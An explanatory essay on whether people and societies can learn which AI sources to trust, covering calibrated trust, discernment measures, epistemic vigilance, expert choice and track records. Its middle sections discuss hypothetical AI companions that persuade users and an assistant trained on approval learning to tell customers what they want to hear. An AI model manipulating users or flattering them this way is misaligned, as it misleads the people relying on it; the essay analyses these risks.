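# Whether societies can learn which AI sources to trust, and whether AI helps them judge

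## What it means to tell reliable AI sources from unreliable ones

Many people now get facts, advice and fact-checks from AI systems, which differ in how often they are right, which way they err and whose interests they serve. Whether a society can learn which of them to trust depends partly on individual judgement and partly on institutions. For example, a woman who has started a new blood-pressure tablet asks two chatbots whether she can keep taking the painkiller she buys at the supermarket. One says yes and the other tells her to stop. Both answers are clear, polite and referenced, and she is not a pharmacist. If she takes the painkiller and feels fine the next week, she has learned very little about which chatbot was right, because the harm might take years to appear or might affect only one person in fifty.

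### Reliability, trust and trustworthiness

An *AI source* is an AI system, or a service built on one, that somebody treats as a supplier of factual claims or advice. Examples include chatbots and the AI summary at the top of a search page. A source's *reliability* is how often its claims are true on a given kind of question, since a chatbot may do very well on drug interactions and badly on local parking rules. Some errors are harmful. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe.

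It would help the woman a lot to know how reliable each chatbot is. Suppose the first is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions about medicines and the second on 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The first is right and the second wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. So when they disagree, the first is right 27 times out of 34, or about 79% of the time. She should side with it, but with less confidence than the 90% she would have had without asking the second. If she knows nothing about either chatbot's reliability, she has no reason to favor one answer over the other. She can still stop the painkiller to be safe, but that won't tell her which chatbot is right.

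*Trust* is a person's readiness to accept what a source says without checking it, and *trustworthiness* is whether the source deserves that readiness. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) makes the same distinction and describes two errors. Overtrust is confidence in a system that does not warrant it, and undertrust is the rejection of a reliable one.

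One person can trust an unreliable source and distrust a reliable one at the same time. Suppose the 90% chatbot writes stiffly and hedges everything, while the 70% chatbot writes warmly and confidently. The woman believes whatever the second one tells her and looks up everything the first one says. If she asks each a hundred questions, she accepts about thirty false answers from the source she trusts, and ninety of her hundred look-ups only confirm answers that were already right. This is plausible because, as Kubsch points out, fluent and confident prose seems trustworthy whether or not it is, and chatbots write fluently about everything.

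*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the source's actual reliability. Kubsch instead judges readers by how they use the evidence they have, arguing that no reader ever sees a system's true reliability. By that standard, a reader who believes a correct answer because it sounded confident is uncalibrated, while a reader who believes a false answer is calibrated if they had no reason to doubt it. This is a fair way to judge individual readers but a poor way to judge a society, because everyone could use their evidence well and still be badly misinformed. The definition based on actual reliability is better for judging societies.

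Still, Kubsch's worry exposes a practical difficulty, because readers need some way to tell whether a source is reliable. They might use a *track record*, which scores the source's past answers against what turned out to be true, or *feedback*, which is later evidence that shows whether an answer was right. The woman with the painkiller has neither, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI sources is over whether people in her position will come to have them.

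An overall accuracy score also doesn't show whether a source's errors have a motive behind them. A source might be right 95% of the time but go wrong mainly on questions where its maker has money at stake. It would deserve much less trust on those questions than its average suggests. Haritz and colleagues note that research on trust between people looks at the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, of which only ability applies easily to software. But questions about benevolence and integrity do apply to the companies that build and run the software.

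Philosophers disagree about how much evidence a listener needs before believing a speaker, a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* traces back to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Those on Hume's side require independent reasons to think the speaker trustworthy. Those on Reid's side allow a listener to believe what she hears unless she has reason for doubt; Reid argued that speakers are naturally honest and listeners naturally credulous. The two sides agree in the painkiller case, because a contradiction between two sources is a reason for doubt. Reid's argument also applies poorly to machines, which have no natural tendency toward honesty to match the listener's credulity. Some philosophers go further and deny that AI output counts as testimony at all, because no speaker takes responsibility for it.

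### Discernment and how to measure it

People trust or distrust sources, but they also judge individual claims. *Discernment* is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) calculates it as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false items, and recommends it as the main measure for evaluating any attempt to help people judge information.

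Suppose a reader believes 70% of the true claims she meets and 40% of the false ones, and with an AI system's help these figures drop to 60% and 30%. Her discernment, the difference between the two figures, is 30 percentage points both before the help (70 − 40) and after it (60 − 30), so she has become more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A study that showed her only false claims would still count the help as a success, because she now believes fewer of them.

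Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two things more formally. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng apply it to belief in news in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*. In their framework, *d′* measures how well a person tells true claims from false ones, and *c* measures how much it takes for the person to accept any claim. If *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it, then *d′* = *z*(share of true claims believed) − *z*(share of false claims believed), and *c* is minus one half of the sum of those two *z* values. For the reader above, *d′* is about 0.78 both before and after the help, while *c* moves from −0.14 to +0.14, from slightly lenient to slightly strict. Gawronski and colleagues add a third factor, myside bias, which is a lower threshold for claims that suit what a person already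 believes.

Is the extra scepticism at least harmless? That depends on what she reads. Count it as a wrong judgement whenever she believes a false claim or fails to believe a true one:

| What 100 claims contain | Wrong judgements before AI help | Wrong judgements after AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 90 true, 10 false | 31 | 39 |
| 50 true, 50 false | 35 | 35 |
| 10 true, 90 false | 39 | 31 |

The new caution helps her when a feed is full of false stories, but it hurts her on ordinary news. Guay and colleagues observe that true news is far more common than false. They also concede that the measure treats believing a false claim and failing to believe a true one as equally bad. Researchers may have reason to change this, since believing a false claim about a drug could easily do more damage than missing a true one.

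The same reader has improved on a rival measure. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) proposes dividing the rate for false items by the rate for true ones. Her ratio falls from 40/70, or 0.57, to 30/60, or 0.50. If half the claims she sees are true, the true share of what she believes rises from 64% to 67%. The ratio makes sense for sharing, because her followers care what share of the claims she passes on is true, but for belief it leaves out the true claims she has stopped believing. Guay and colleagues sensibly recommend taking the difference between the two rates as the main result, then looking separately at what happened to true and to false claims.

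*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin, a little over one standard deviation. It also found that people are somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. An AI helper that only adds doubt would therefore make the average reader more likely to reject true news, which is already the more common error. These experiments used headlines, though, and the false ones were false enough for a fact-checker to have taken them up. A chatbot's errors are written in the same style as its correct answers, and people may well be worse at spotting them.

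A reader can become more discerning simply by trusting a good source. Suppose that, instead of judging for herself, she defers to a source that classifies 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly. She will believe 90% of the truths and 10% of the falsehoods, a gap of 80 points, without having learned anything about the claims. Choosing the right source can do more for her than years of practice, but her discernment lasts only as long as her access to a good source. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a small month-long study, suggests that judging well with AI help is different from judging well alone.

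### Why a group's discernment is more than an average

*Collective discernment* is how well a group's shared judgements and choice of sources separate true from false. The average of the members' scores is an incomplete measure of it because it leaves out at least three things.

How well a group judges depends partly on whose judgments its members read. Suppose eight people in a group of ten judge correctly 80% of the time and the other two do no better than chance, at 50%. The average is 74%, but if the two poor judges write nearly everything the rest read, the accuracy of the group's shared beliefs will be close to 50%.

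It also matters whether sources share errors. Five friends who are each right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, will reach the right answer by majority vote about 84% of the time. If all five instead repeat the answer of the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, each friend is as accurate as before, but the majority is right only 70% of the time because all five make the same mistakes.

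Institutions also do some of the checking. Kubsch describes science as a network in which people and instruments depend on one another's work and evaluate it. No single check has to be perfect, because a later one can catch what an earlier one missed. If three independent checks each catch half the errors that reach them, one error in eight survives. With only two checks, one in four survives, so twice as many errors reach the public even though readers' judgment is no worse. For AI sources, one such check could be an *independent evaluator*, a body that tests AI systems and that their makers do not control.

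The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alvin Goldman with the most influential version of this approach, which assesses social practices by how reliably they produce true beliefs. It also describes Margaret Gilbert's view that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to it as a body, whatever each of them privately thinks. A medical association can endorse sound advice on painkillers that many of its members have never looked into. A group can also hold to a mistake that most of its members would reject if asked.

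### How many people use AI sources, and how far they trust them

AI use is growing quickly, and many more people use it for information in general than for news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports findings from a 2026 survey on generative AI by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre. In the six countries the survey has followed since 2024, 51% of people use AI chatbots weekly. In the past week, 38% had used AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, while 20% had used it for advice and 9% for news.

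American figures for news look similar. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% said they never do. An even smaller share, 8% of US adults, were using chatbots to learn about the elections before the November midterms, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

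These numbers cover people who choose to use a chatbot, but many more see AI answers without asking for them. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes, and that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. The search company chooses the AI source for these readers, so a small number of people make much of a society's "choice" of sources.

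Surveys of different people about different kinds of information have found very different levels of trust in AI. In an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans, Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, found that only 12% trusted chatbots for political information most of the time or nearly always, compared with 37% for traditional media. More than half almost never trusted chatbots for this. Simon reports that in the nine countries of the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 75% of users trusted what AI told them on factual questions, 76% for advice and 72% for news.

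Differences in who was surveyed explain most of the conflict. Shin's figures cover the whole public but only politics, while Simon's cover people who had already chosen to use AI for the task. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers both groups in one survey and finds that 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, including 44% of chatbot users and 17% of everyone else. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are reliable, or more trusting people may have been more likely to start using chatbots. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

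None of these figures shows whether people's trust is calibrated, because none compares it with the reliability of the systems they were using. Of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Pew that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, as Haner reports, so many users clearly don't believe everything they read. But people notice the errors they have some way to check, and the painkiller question was hard because the woman had no way to check the answer. Most people also don't use AI for its reliability. Asked why they use it, 64% in Simon's figures chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said that they get more reliable information from it than from other sources.

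The Reuters Institute found that, across 45 markets, 33% of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Readers there may have good reason to want a second opinion on their newspapers, but they also need a way to know whether the chatbot is a better judge than they are.

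## The optimistic and the pessimistic argument

Optimists expect people to sort good AI sources from bad ones over time, much as they sort good car mechanics from bad ones. Their argument needs six premises:

1. People want accurate answers on questions that matter to them.
2. They get evidence about which AI sources give accurate answers.
3. They read that evidence correctly.
4. Reliable AI sources can out-argue unreliable ones.
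5. Reliable sources stay reliable when others try to corrupt the material they draw on.
6. Good individual choices add up to good collective ones.

If all six are true, people come to rely mainly on reliable AI sources, and their shared beliefs improve. It isn't enough that people want accurate answers, get evidence about who gives them and read it correctly. That would be enough for kitchen scales, which anyone can test once and then leave alone, but an unreliable chatbot can argue back and persuade a reader that its rival is at fault. A reliable chatbot that draws on web pages can become unreliable later if somebody publishes many false pages for it to find. And if everybody picks the same good chatbot, few people are left who would notice its mistakes.

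The pessimistic argument denies one or more of these premises. One serious failure is enough, because the optimistic argument needs every premise. For example, the woman who asked two chatbots about her painkiller wants the right answer and would take good evidence seriously, but she has no evidence, so the optimistic argument fails in her case.

Some failures do much more harm than others. Suppose a whole town chooses between the same two chatbots, one right on 90% of questions about medicines and the other on 70%. If the townspeople have good evidence and read it well, they all choose the better one, and 90% of the answers they get are right. If they have no evidence and choose at random, 80% are right. If they misread the evidence, and four in five choose the worse chatbot because it is more charming, 74% are right. If they all choose the better chatbot and somebody then corrupts its sources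 until it is right only 60% of the time, they do worse than if they had chosen at random.

To refute the optimist's conclusion, a pessimist has to show both that a premise is false and that nothing else makes up for it. If every chatbot were right 99% of the time about medicines, it would hardly matter that the woman can't tell them apart. A regulator that tested chatbots and banned the bad ones would protect even people who misread all the evidence. The answer may also differ by topic, since people find out quickly whether a chatbot was right about tomorrow's weather but may never find out whether it was right about a drug.

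### Why people might be hard to fool

One general reason for optimism is that people have always had to deal with unreliable information from each other. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans evolved a set of mental abilities, which it calls epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. The greatest danger is that speakers sometimes gain by misleading. If honest error were the only danger, listeners could do fairly well by believing everyone, since other people are wrong about as often as they are. But if listeners believed everything, speakers who gain by misleading would lie freely, and people would stop listening because it would no longer be worthwhile. Since humans talk to each other all the time, the paper infers that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from communication on average, and that this ability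 evolved together with communication.

Even imperfect vigilance would help a listener. Suppose, in a made-up example, that she gains 1 from believing a true message and loses 3 from believing a false one. If she believes everything, she comes out ahead on average only when more than 75% of messages are true. If she can reject half of the false messages while keeping all the true ones, that threshold falls to 60%. Liars also gain less from talking to her, so they have less reason to try.

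Three-year-olds already prefer informants who mean well and who have been right before, and four-year-olds expect a dishonest informant to say false things. But Sperber and colleagues report that even trained adults struggle to spot a lie from a speaker's manner, including when the speaker is three years old. Vigilance depends more on whether the speaker knows the subject, whether they have a reason to mislead, and whether the claim fits what the listener already believes.

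The laboratory evidence that people are gullible is weaker than it looks. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, then told them whether each was true or false. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, as if belief came first and doubt only afterwards. But the meaning of a Hopi word didn't matter to the participants. When other experimenters used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

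In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Barnes (2021) applies the evolutionary argument to AI. If natural selection favoured people who could manipulate others and resist manipulation themselves, few easy tricks should remain for a machine to find. Barnes therefore doesn't expect a short exchange with an untrusted party to change what people do in important ways. Evidence on political persuasion fits this. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and the propaganda effects Barnes found were only about one or two percentage points of the vote. But most of that propaganda was also limited, sometimes to a few minutes of television a week.

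All this is good evidence about strangers who have something to gain. It is much weaker evidence about honest error, because Sperber and colleagues set that problem aside, reasoning that other people are about as competent as the listener. This isn't true of AI sources. A chatbot may know far more than its user about kidney function and less about which bus goes to the clinic, and human evolution did not prepare anyone to guess which subjects it knows well. The painkiller question concerns honest error, since the woman doesn't suspect either chatbot of wishing her harm.

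Sperber and colleagues are also much more pessimistic about whole populations than about individuals. They call vigilance short-sighted. In conversation, a person may notice that two friends are repeating the same rumour, but she will rarely ask whether a thousand people who recommend a product each have their own reasons. Many reputations spread only because other people already accept them, and a chatbot could come to be known as reliable in this way. Even people who choose well individually and are hard to fool face to face could then choose badly as a group. Sperber and colleagues look to institutions for better filtering. For example, better-qualified doctors examine and certify new doctors so that patients don't have to assess them.

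### Whether vigilance works on machines

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, later gathered evidence that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail. Kubsch accepts Mercier's case for human speakers, who risk their reputations, but denies that it applies to AI. A chatbot loses nothing when it is wrong, and its maker can lose customers only if they find out about the error.

The failure might have a more fundamental cause than a missing penalty. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that chatbots have "honest non-signals", real qualities that people take as signs of something else. A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, because such fluency takes work. A language model is fluent without that work. It is also patient and attentive without effort, whereas a person's attention usually shows that she cares. A vigilant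 listener looks for reasons to doubt a claim and tends to accept it if she finds none.

People have learned to ignore many signals that are easy to produce, such as the word "best" in an advertisement. Maynard gives reasons why this is harder with chatbots. Their answers look as if they took effort, respond to the user's own situation and come from something with no visible motive. Buyers are wary of a salesperson who earns a commission, which a chatbot does not, although the company behind it may have a strong interest in what its users believe. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis and concedes to the optimists that much of human vigilance is learned. People became sceptical of advertising within decades, and they could become sceptical of fluent machines too.

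But learning to ignore fluency would only partly solve the problem. A reader who stops being impressed by good prose will trust all chatbots less, including the reliable ones. To tell them apart, she needs a cue that varies with accuracy, and references might be one. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that an advanced model drafted without consulting the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated. Fabricated references look real on the page, but anyone who looks them up can tell the difference.

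### Long relationships with assistants and companions

The evolutionary argument applies to short contacts with parties whom people have no reason to trust. Barnes replies that AI systems could form longer relationships with people and gain their trust. Friends and spouses probably influence people's views far more than any campaign does, though good data are hard to get. Human time limits this kind of influence, so a political party can't assign a charming full-time companion to every voter, but a company with a popular AI assistant, tutor, therapist or romantic partner could come close.

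Vigilance gives little protection here because it works partly by accepting what trusted people say, and somebody who has been kind and useful for months has met the usual tests for trust. As Barnes points out, even temporary persuasion is enough if people come to prefer the system's advice and return to it before the effect of the last conversation wears off.

Barnes describes three such systems. After talking to the most extreme one for as long as they liked, half of people would trust it above all other sources for at least the next few days, even if they had been warned that it might lie and show them fake videos. The second, more modest system is a companion that, after some months, would sway half of its users as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner does, with its makers choosing the opinions. The third is an assistant that people come to trust more than their friends.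 Barnes gives a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated work could produce the extreme system at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance for each of the others, but calls these numbers very made-up. The estimates depend on timing as well as on whether such persuasion is possible.

This can happen without anyone setting out to build a persuader. Barnes expects an assistant trained on customers' approval to learn to tell them what they want to hear. A company that did set out to build a persuader could collect the data cheaply. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations, and the company can ask each person afterwards what they now believe. Finding out whether the new belief is true costs much more. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) makes the same point about training in general: developers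 can measure whether a system persuades people more easily than whether it persuades them of something true. This counts against the premise that reliable systems can out-argue unreliable ones, though only experiments can show by how much.

Barnes wrote before chatbots were in wide use. About half the people in the six countries that the Reuters Institute follows now use one every week, so at least some of the contact that the argument requires exists. But somebody who has asked an assistant two thousand questions has probably caught a few mistakes and learned from them, unless the assistant is reliable only where its users can check. Barnes also had doubts about the argument, noting that most past alarms about declining public judgement seem to have been wrong and that social media probably does not increase polarisation.

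### Whether people will learn to mistrust bad sources

Two large experiments found that chatbots persuade mainly by offering facts and evidence, a result that Stafford (2025) calls good news in *Language models are persuasive*. A pessimist might expect each political side to have its chatbots cite facts that support it, and invent them when the real ones run out, until facts lose their value. Stafford replies that this assumes people would keep trusting the chatbots however bad they became. The persuasion in the experiments depended on participants giving the chatbots the benefit of the doubt, so Stafford argues that if chatbots start spreading lies, people will trust them less and the chatbots will become less persuasive.

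Stafford compares chatbots to books. People have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and nobody concludes that books can persuade anyone of anything. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because readers rely on authors, publishers and reviewers rather than trusting books as a class. Everyone who buys a book also gets the same text, so one expert can expose its errors to all the other readers. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, and the next person may get a different one, so many people might each catch a small mistake without anyone seeing the pattern.

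Motivated reasoning could also make it harder to learn which sources to trust, because people make excuses for sources they want to trust. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a chatbot is a good one, which gets 10% of answers wrong, and a 10% chance that it is a bad one, which gets 30% wrong. It is actually the bad one. She checks thirty answers and finds nine errors. If she counts all nine and applies Bayes' rule, her confidence that the chatbot is good drops from 90% to about 8%. But if the chatbot is on her side in politics and she dismisses six of the errors as nitpicking by her opponents, she counts only three errors and twenty-one correct answers, and her confidence rises to more than 98%. In this example, excusing about half of the errors stops her from learning, and excusing more makes her trust the bad chatbot more the longer she uses it.

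Real groups sometimes behave like this. Boyer, in *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, describes committed believers who make dissenters unwelcome and hesitate to admit even a neutral observer to officially public meetings. Boyer thinks such people have dropped their normal vigilance. Sperber and colleagues describe a quieter version, in which a revered authority says something that followers would otherwise reject. The followers assume that the statement has a deeper meaning and leave it to the authority to explain, rather than doubting the authority.

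The disagreement is about how much trust a bad chatbot would keep, and for how long. Stafford is probably right about most everyday questions, such as how to remove a stain, because few people are loyal to a chatbot's opinion on them. Motivated reasoning matters most in politics, religion and other subjects where a belief also marks which side someone is on. On medical questions like the woman's, loyalty is rarely the problem, but the learning that Stafford expects is slow because people seldom find out that the answer was wrong.

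### Why early conditions might matter

If people learn to mistrust bad sources only slowly, what happens in the meantime matters a lot. In a 2024 essay, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that good and bad judgement each reinforce themselves. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear to them, it says, but those who start with poor judgement can't see which methods lead to the truth, so they choose badly and their judgement stays poor. People who start with good judgement pick good tools, and their judgement improves.

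Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* adds two loops specific to AI. Companies train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so early errors can pass to later systems. Early systems also shape what users expect from an AI, which affects what companies can sell next. A mediocre assistant that becomes popular early may therefore stay popular after better ones exist, because people already trust it.

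Reinforcement alone doesn't determine whether early differences in discernment grow, because other forces counteract it. Suppose a society's discernment is two points above its usual level, and each year the gap is multiplied by a constant factor *k*. If *k* is 1.2, the gap grows to about twelve points after ten years, and a society that started two points below its usual level ends up about twelve below. If *k* is 0.8, both societies end up within a quarter of a point of their usual level, so their early luck hardly matters. Forethought in effect claims that AI could push *k* above 1 and keep it there for some time.

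Forethought concedes that two forces have limited it in the past. One is effort. Spreading falsehood widely takes many willing helpers and tends to provoke opposition, while people check claims less carefully when everything seems to be going well. The other is adaptation. When public information gets worse, people lose trust and find new ways to check claims, and when it gets better, deceivers become more subtle. Forethought expects AI to weaken both forces, since machines can replace the helpers and change conditions faster than people adapt. It also grants that there are limits in both directions. Some questions are too uncertain for anyone to answer well, and people can't be made to believe just anything, though AI might make them more suggestible by cutting them off from outside views.

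The evidence for a *k* above 1 is thin. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as a case of good judgement leading to better judgement, and cults as a case of bad judgement leading to worse. But most cults stay small and leave the society around them unchanged, so they are better evidence that AI could trap some groups than that it could trap everybody. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) is speculative fiction about such traps, in which AI systems help people rationalise false beliefs indefinitely. Forethought considers its argument about early conditions weaker than its argument that AI's influence will be large.

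One reason to act early doesn't depend on the value of *k*. Forethought observes that people may support a new method of finding the truth while they expect it to agree with them, and oppose it once they learn that it doesn't. Two political parties could probably agree today on how to test chatbots for accuracy about crime or immigration, but they would find it much harder after the results came out.

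## How a non-expert can judge rival AI systems

The woman with the painkiller has no medical training, and her two chatbots contradict each other. Optimists assume that people like her can get evidence about which source is accurate and interpret it correctly. Philosophers worked on this problem before chatbots existed. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. His novice has no opinion on the subject or doesn't trust the one she has, so she can't simply side with the expert who agrees with her.

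The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the problem of choosing between rival AI systems the "subject/2-AI" problem. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, considers it almost identical to the problem of choosing between rival human experts. Bell doubts that today's AI systems have the intentions that testimony normally requires, but recommends reasoning about them as if they were human witnesses where that helps. One difference is that anyone can ask a chatbot five hundred test questions in an afternoon, which would be impractical with a surgeon. Another is that two chatbots may have learned from much the same text, so their opinions can be far less independent than those of two doctors.

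### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman suggests that a novice comparing two experts look at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges ("meta-experts") think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to someone who can't check them. One chatbot might tell the woman that taking her painkiller with her tablet strains the kidneys. She understands the claim but can't check it, so it gives her no direct reason to believe the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn something by watching the two sides argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more.

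With chatbots, she can run this debate herself by pasting each one's answer into the other and asking for a reply. But a language model can write a plausible reply to almost any objection, and it may also abandon a correct answer just because someone challenged it. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice in debating. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do for expert witnesses. The debate is more useful if it turns up something she can check. For example, if a chatbot quotes a warning from the leaflet in the tablet's box, she can look for it in the leaflet.

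A non-expert can judge a doctor partly by degrees and licences, which reflect assessments by other experts. Chatbots have published test results instead, which deserve as much trust as the people who ran the tests.

A source's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A favourable conclusion is weak evidence when it comes from a source that almost never reaches an unfavourable one. The woman could use this if a painkiller manufacturer ran one of her chatbots and a patients' charity ran the other. More often, two technology companies run them and both want her to keep using their product, so their interests give her no reason to prefer either answer. A bias shared by a whole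 field is even harder for an outsider to notice, because the experts who might confirm an answer share it.

### When agreement between AI systems is evidence

Suppose the woman asks a third chatbot, and it also tells her to stop taking the painkiller. How much should this change her mind? Goldman answers with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Call the hypothesis H, and let X and Y be two sources that both assert it. Their joint evidence multiplies the odds of H by

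[P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and not H)]

where the upright bar means "given". The left-hand bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds to it. If Y repeats whatever X says, Y is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so the right-hand bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Y doesn't have to be a perfect copy for this to happen. If Y follows X 80% of the time, and does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong, the bracket is still 1. A second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree with a truth than with a mistake.

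Suppose two chatbots are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the woman starts out undecided. If one answers "stop", the odds are 4 to 1 that stopping is right. If the chatbots err independently, a second "stop" raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Now suppose they were trained on similar text, so that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, instead of the 20% expected if their errors were independent. They are then both right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%, so their agreement makes the odds only 6 to 1, or 86%. The 60% is invented, but any tendency to err on the same questions makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently.

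The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts' opinions as independent unless she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have usually learned from some of the same authorities. His objection applies even more strongly to AI models, which learn from much of the same web and sometimes from one another's output.

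Counting the sources on each side can therefore mislead. Suppose seven apps recommend that the woman carry on with the painkiller, but all seven run on one underlying model that is right 80% of the time. A pharmacist and a nurse, who are also right 80% of the time and err independently, tell her to stop. The seven apps give combined odds of only 4 to 1 for carrying on, while the two people give odds of 16 to 1 for stopping. Overall, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of stopping, although seven of the nine sources recommended carrying on.

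According to Goldman, a second source can add evidence by reaching its answer independently, as a second eyewitness does, or by examining the reasons for the first answer and being ready to reject them. If one chatbot answers from memory, another that looks up the official leaflet adds evidence. Asking a second chatbot whether the first one's answer is right adds evidence only if the second would have caught a mistake.

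In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser tool for checking statistical claims in an article, with an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table of the data and a chart builder. Participants trusted the AI more when several tools agreed and less when its answers were inconsistent, and they checked its conclusions mainly with charts. It is sensible to trust the AI more when a chart agrees with it, because the chart shows the data itself. Agreement between the automatic check and the chat is much weaker evidence if the same model runs both.

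### How many checks a track record takes

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can score answers on a subject she doesn't understand because some answers that take expertise to find become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see it. Someone who has no idea why the air conditioning broke down can tell when it works again. Such problems often have thousands of possible answers, so a source that keeps solving them is unlikely to be guessing.

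It is much harder to tell a good source from a slightly worse one. Suppose a chatbot is right about medicines either 90% or 80% of the time, and the woman considers both equally likely. Each right answer she checks multiplies the odds that it is the 90% kind by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, which halves them. If the chatbot really is right 90% of the time, the natural logarithm of the odds rises on average by

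0.9 × ln 1.125 + 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.037

per check. The unit of this quantity is the nat. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so she needs about 80 checked answers on average. The same calculation for other pairs gives very different numbers:

| Actual accuracy | Alternative she wants to rule out | Average number of checks for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 70% | 26 |
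| 90% | 80% | 82 |
| 95% | 90% | 179 |
| 99% | 98% | 960 |

A handful of checks will expose a source that is only guessing. As AI sources improve, they become harder to rank from experience, but the ranking also matters less, because a user who picks a 98% accurate source over a 99% accurate one gets only one more wrong answer in a hundred. Sources of middling accuracy are more of a problem. Choosing an 80% accurate source over a 90% accurate one gives the user ten more wrong answers in a hundred, and avoiding that mistake takes dozens of checks.

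A non-expert can save work by asking two chatbots the same yes-or-no questions and looking up only those on which they disagree. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, and they err independently, they will disagree on about 26 of every 100 questions, and the better one will be right on about 18 of those. Each time a chatbot wins a disagreement, the odds that it is the better one are multiplied by 2.25, so a lead of four wins is enough to move even odds past 20 to 1. Reaching that lead takes about 37 questions on average, but only ten look-ups. However, she never looks up the questions that both get wrong, so she doesn't learn how accurate either chatbot is.

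Even ten look-ups are too many if the truth takes years to appear, but a group can do better than one person. Eighty patients who each have one checked answer can pool them into a record that none of them could build alone, provided they all used the same model. But companies often replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name, so last year's record may be a poor guide to this year's model.

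### From questions people can check to questions they can't

A track record covers only the questions that somebody could check. Barnes's imagined assistant is very good on everyday matters where its users know the truth, such as when the shop closes and which train is late. Half of its users then expect it to be more reliable than their friends on questions where they don't know the truth, and let it filter their news.

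It isn't foolish to trust an AI system on questions we can't check because it does well on those we can, since people judge human experts in much the same way. Goldman argues that once a novice has verified a few experts, she can reasonably trust the people they trained or vouch for. A doctor who sets bones well has also passed exams in subjects where patients never see the results. But an AI system's abilities can be much more uneven. Its maker also hears complaints about errors that users notice, such as wrong train times, and fixes them, but gets no complaints about the errors users miss.

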